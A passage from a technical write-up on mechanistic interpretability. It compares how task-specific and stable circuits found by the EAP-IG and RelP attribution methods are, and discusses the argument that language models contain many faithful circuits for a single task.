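To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, they removed it and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. They estimated each unit's effect with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a unit's activation between two versions of a prompt by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the answer, but calculate that estimate differently.

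| | Attention heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components look stable because they contain much the same MLP layers for every task. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task but vary a lot from prompt to prompt. SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B were about as task-specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often across prompts.

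A comparison of dictionaries with different L0 should therefore use the same prompt for both. If one graph came from a sum containing 36 and the other from a sum containing 48, most of the fine-grained nodes might differ even if both graphs used the same dictionary. The few components that prompts share can still be important. The recurring neurons covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, but removing them did substantial damage on most tasks.

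The attribution method affects the circuit at least as much as the prompt does. With the same model, task and units, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for large components and 0.16 for neurons. Circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 for large components when both came from EAP-IG. An index of 0.2 between circuits at two L0s would therefore mean no more disagreement than two standard methods produce on identical units, even though it would seem like strong disagreement on its own.

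### If many circuits are faithful, does disagreement matter?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has no single circuit for a task. If that is right, graphs from two L0s could differ without either being wrong, and we might learn nothing from comparing them.

Their main example is indirect object identification in GPT-2. After "Alice and Bob left the office, and Bob sent an email to", the model should prefer "Alice" to "Bob". They searched for small sets of edges between attention heads and MLP layers that could solve the task with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both solved every test case but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

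Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit over 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 appeared in every circuit. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because an intersection can only shrink as searches are added. An edge that each search had a 90% chance of finding would appear in all 20 circuits 12% of the time.

The circuits overlapped little, but the few edges they shared were important. A set of 11 common edges solved more than 90% of cases by itself, and a single path of three edges solved 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues excluded those three edges, their search no longer found a circuit that solved more than 80% of the full task. After they split the task by the order of the names, the search did find good circuits without those edges. Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model had almost no effect, while cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Tests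 that removed one edge at a time would therefore have missed their importance.

Finding a set of components that is enough to produce an answer is also different from explaining how the model produced it. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 5. Any five components are then enough, so there are 252 minimal circuits, and some pairs of them share no components. The only full account is still that all ten contribute equally. In Chen and colleagues' own theoretical explanation, many subsets of contributions similarly add up to nearly the same total, and the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin that the small differences don't change it.

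An attribution graph would list all ten contributions. Once the dictionary and the prompt are fixed, its edges can be calculated directly, without searching for a sufficient subset. Heavy pruning can bring back the choice among explanations that Chen and colleagues exploit, because it might keep five of the ten contributions and drop the rest. Training can also bring it back, because it can find different dictionaries with similar error.

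Stricter requirements also reduce the number of acceptable circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to give the right answer with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Under the stricter requirement, the lowest overlap between any two runs rose from 0.064 to 0.340 on the name task and from 0.109 to 0.344 on a programming task. The requirement on transcoders is stricter still, since they have to reproduce the full output of every layer, but the disagreement between seeds shows that considerable freedom remains.

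So the argument does weaken the evidence from low node overlap. If graphs at L0 values of 30 and 150 have few nodes in common, we cannot infer that either is wrong. We cannot even infer that the L0 caused the difference, unless the overlap is clearly lower than between two seeds at the same L0. The argument does not apply when two graphs predict different effects for the same change to the model, since at most one of the predictions can be correct. The CLT and PLT accounts of the MIT licence differ in this way, and a researcher can test for the general verb preference in the model without relying on either dictionary.
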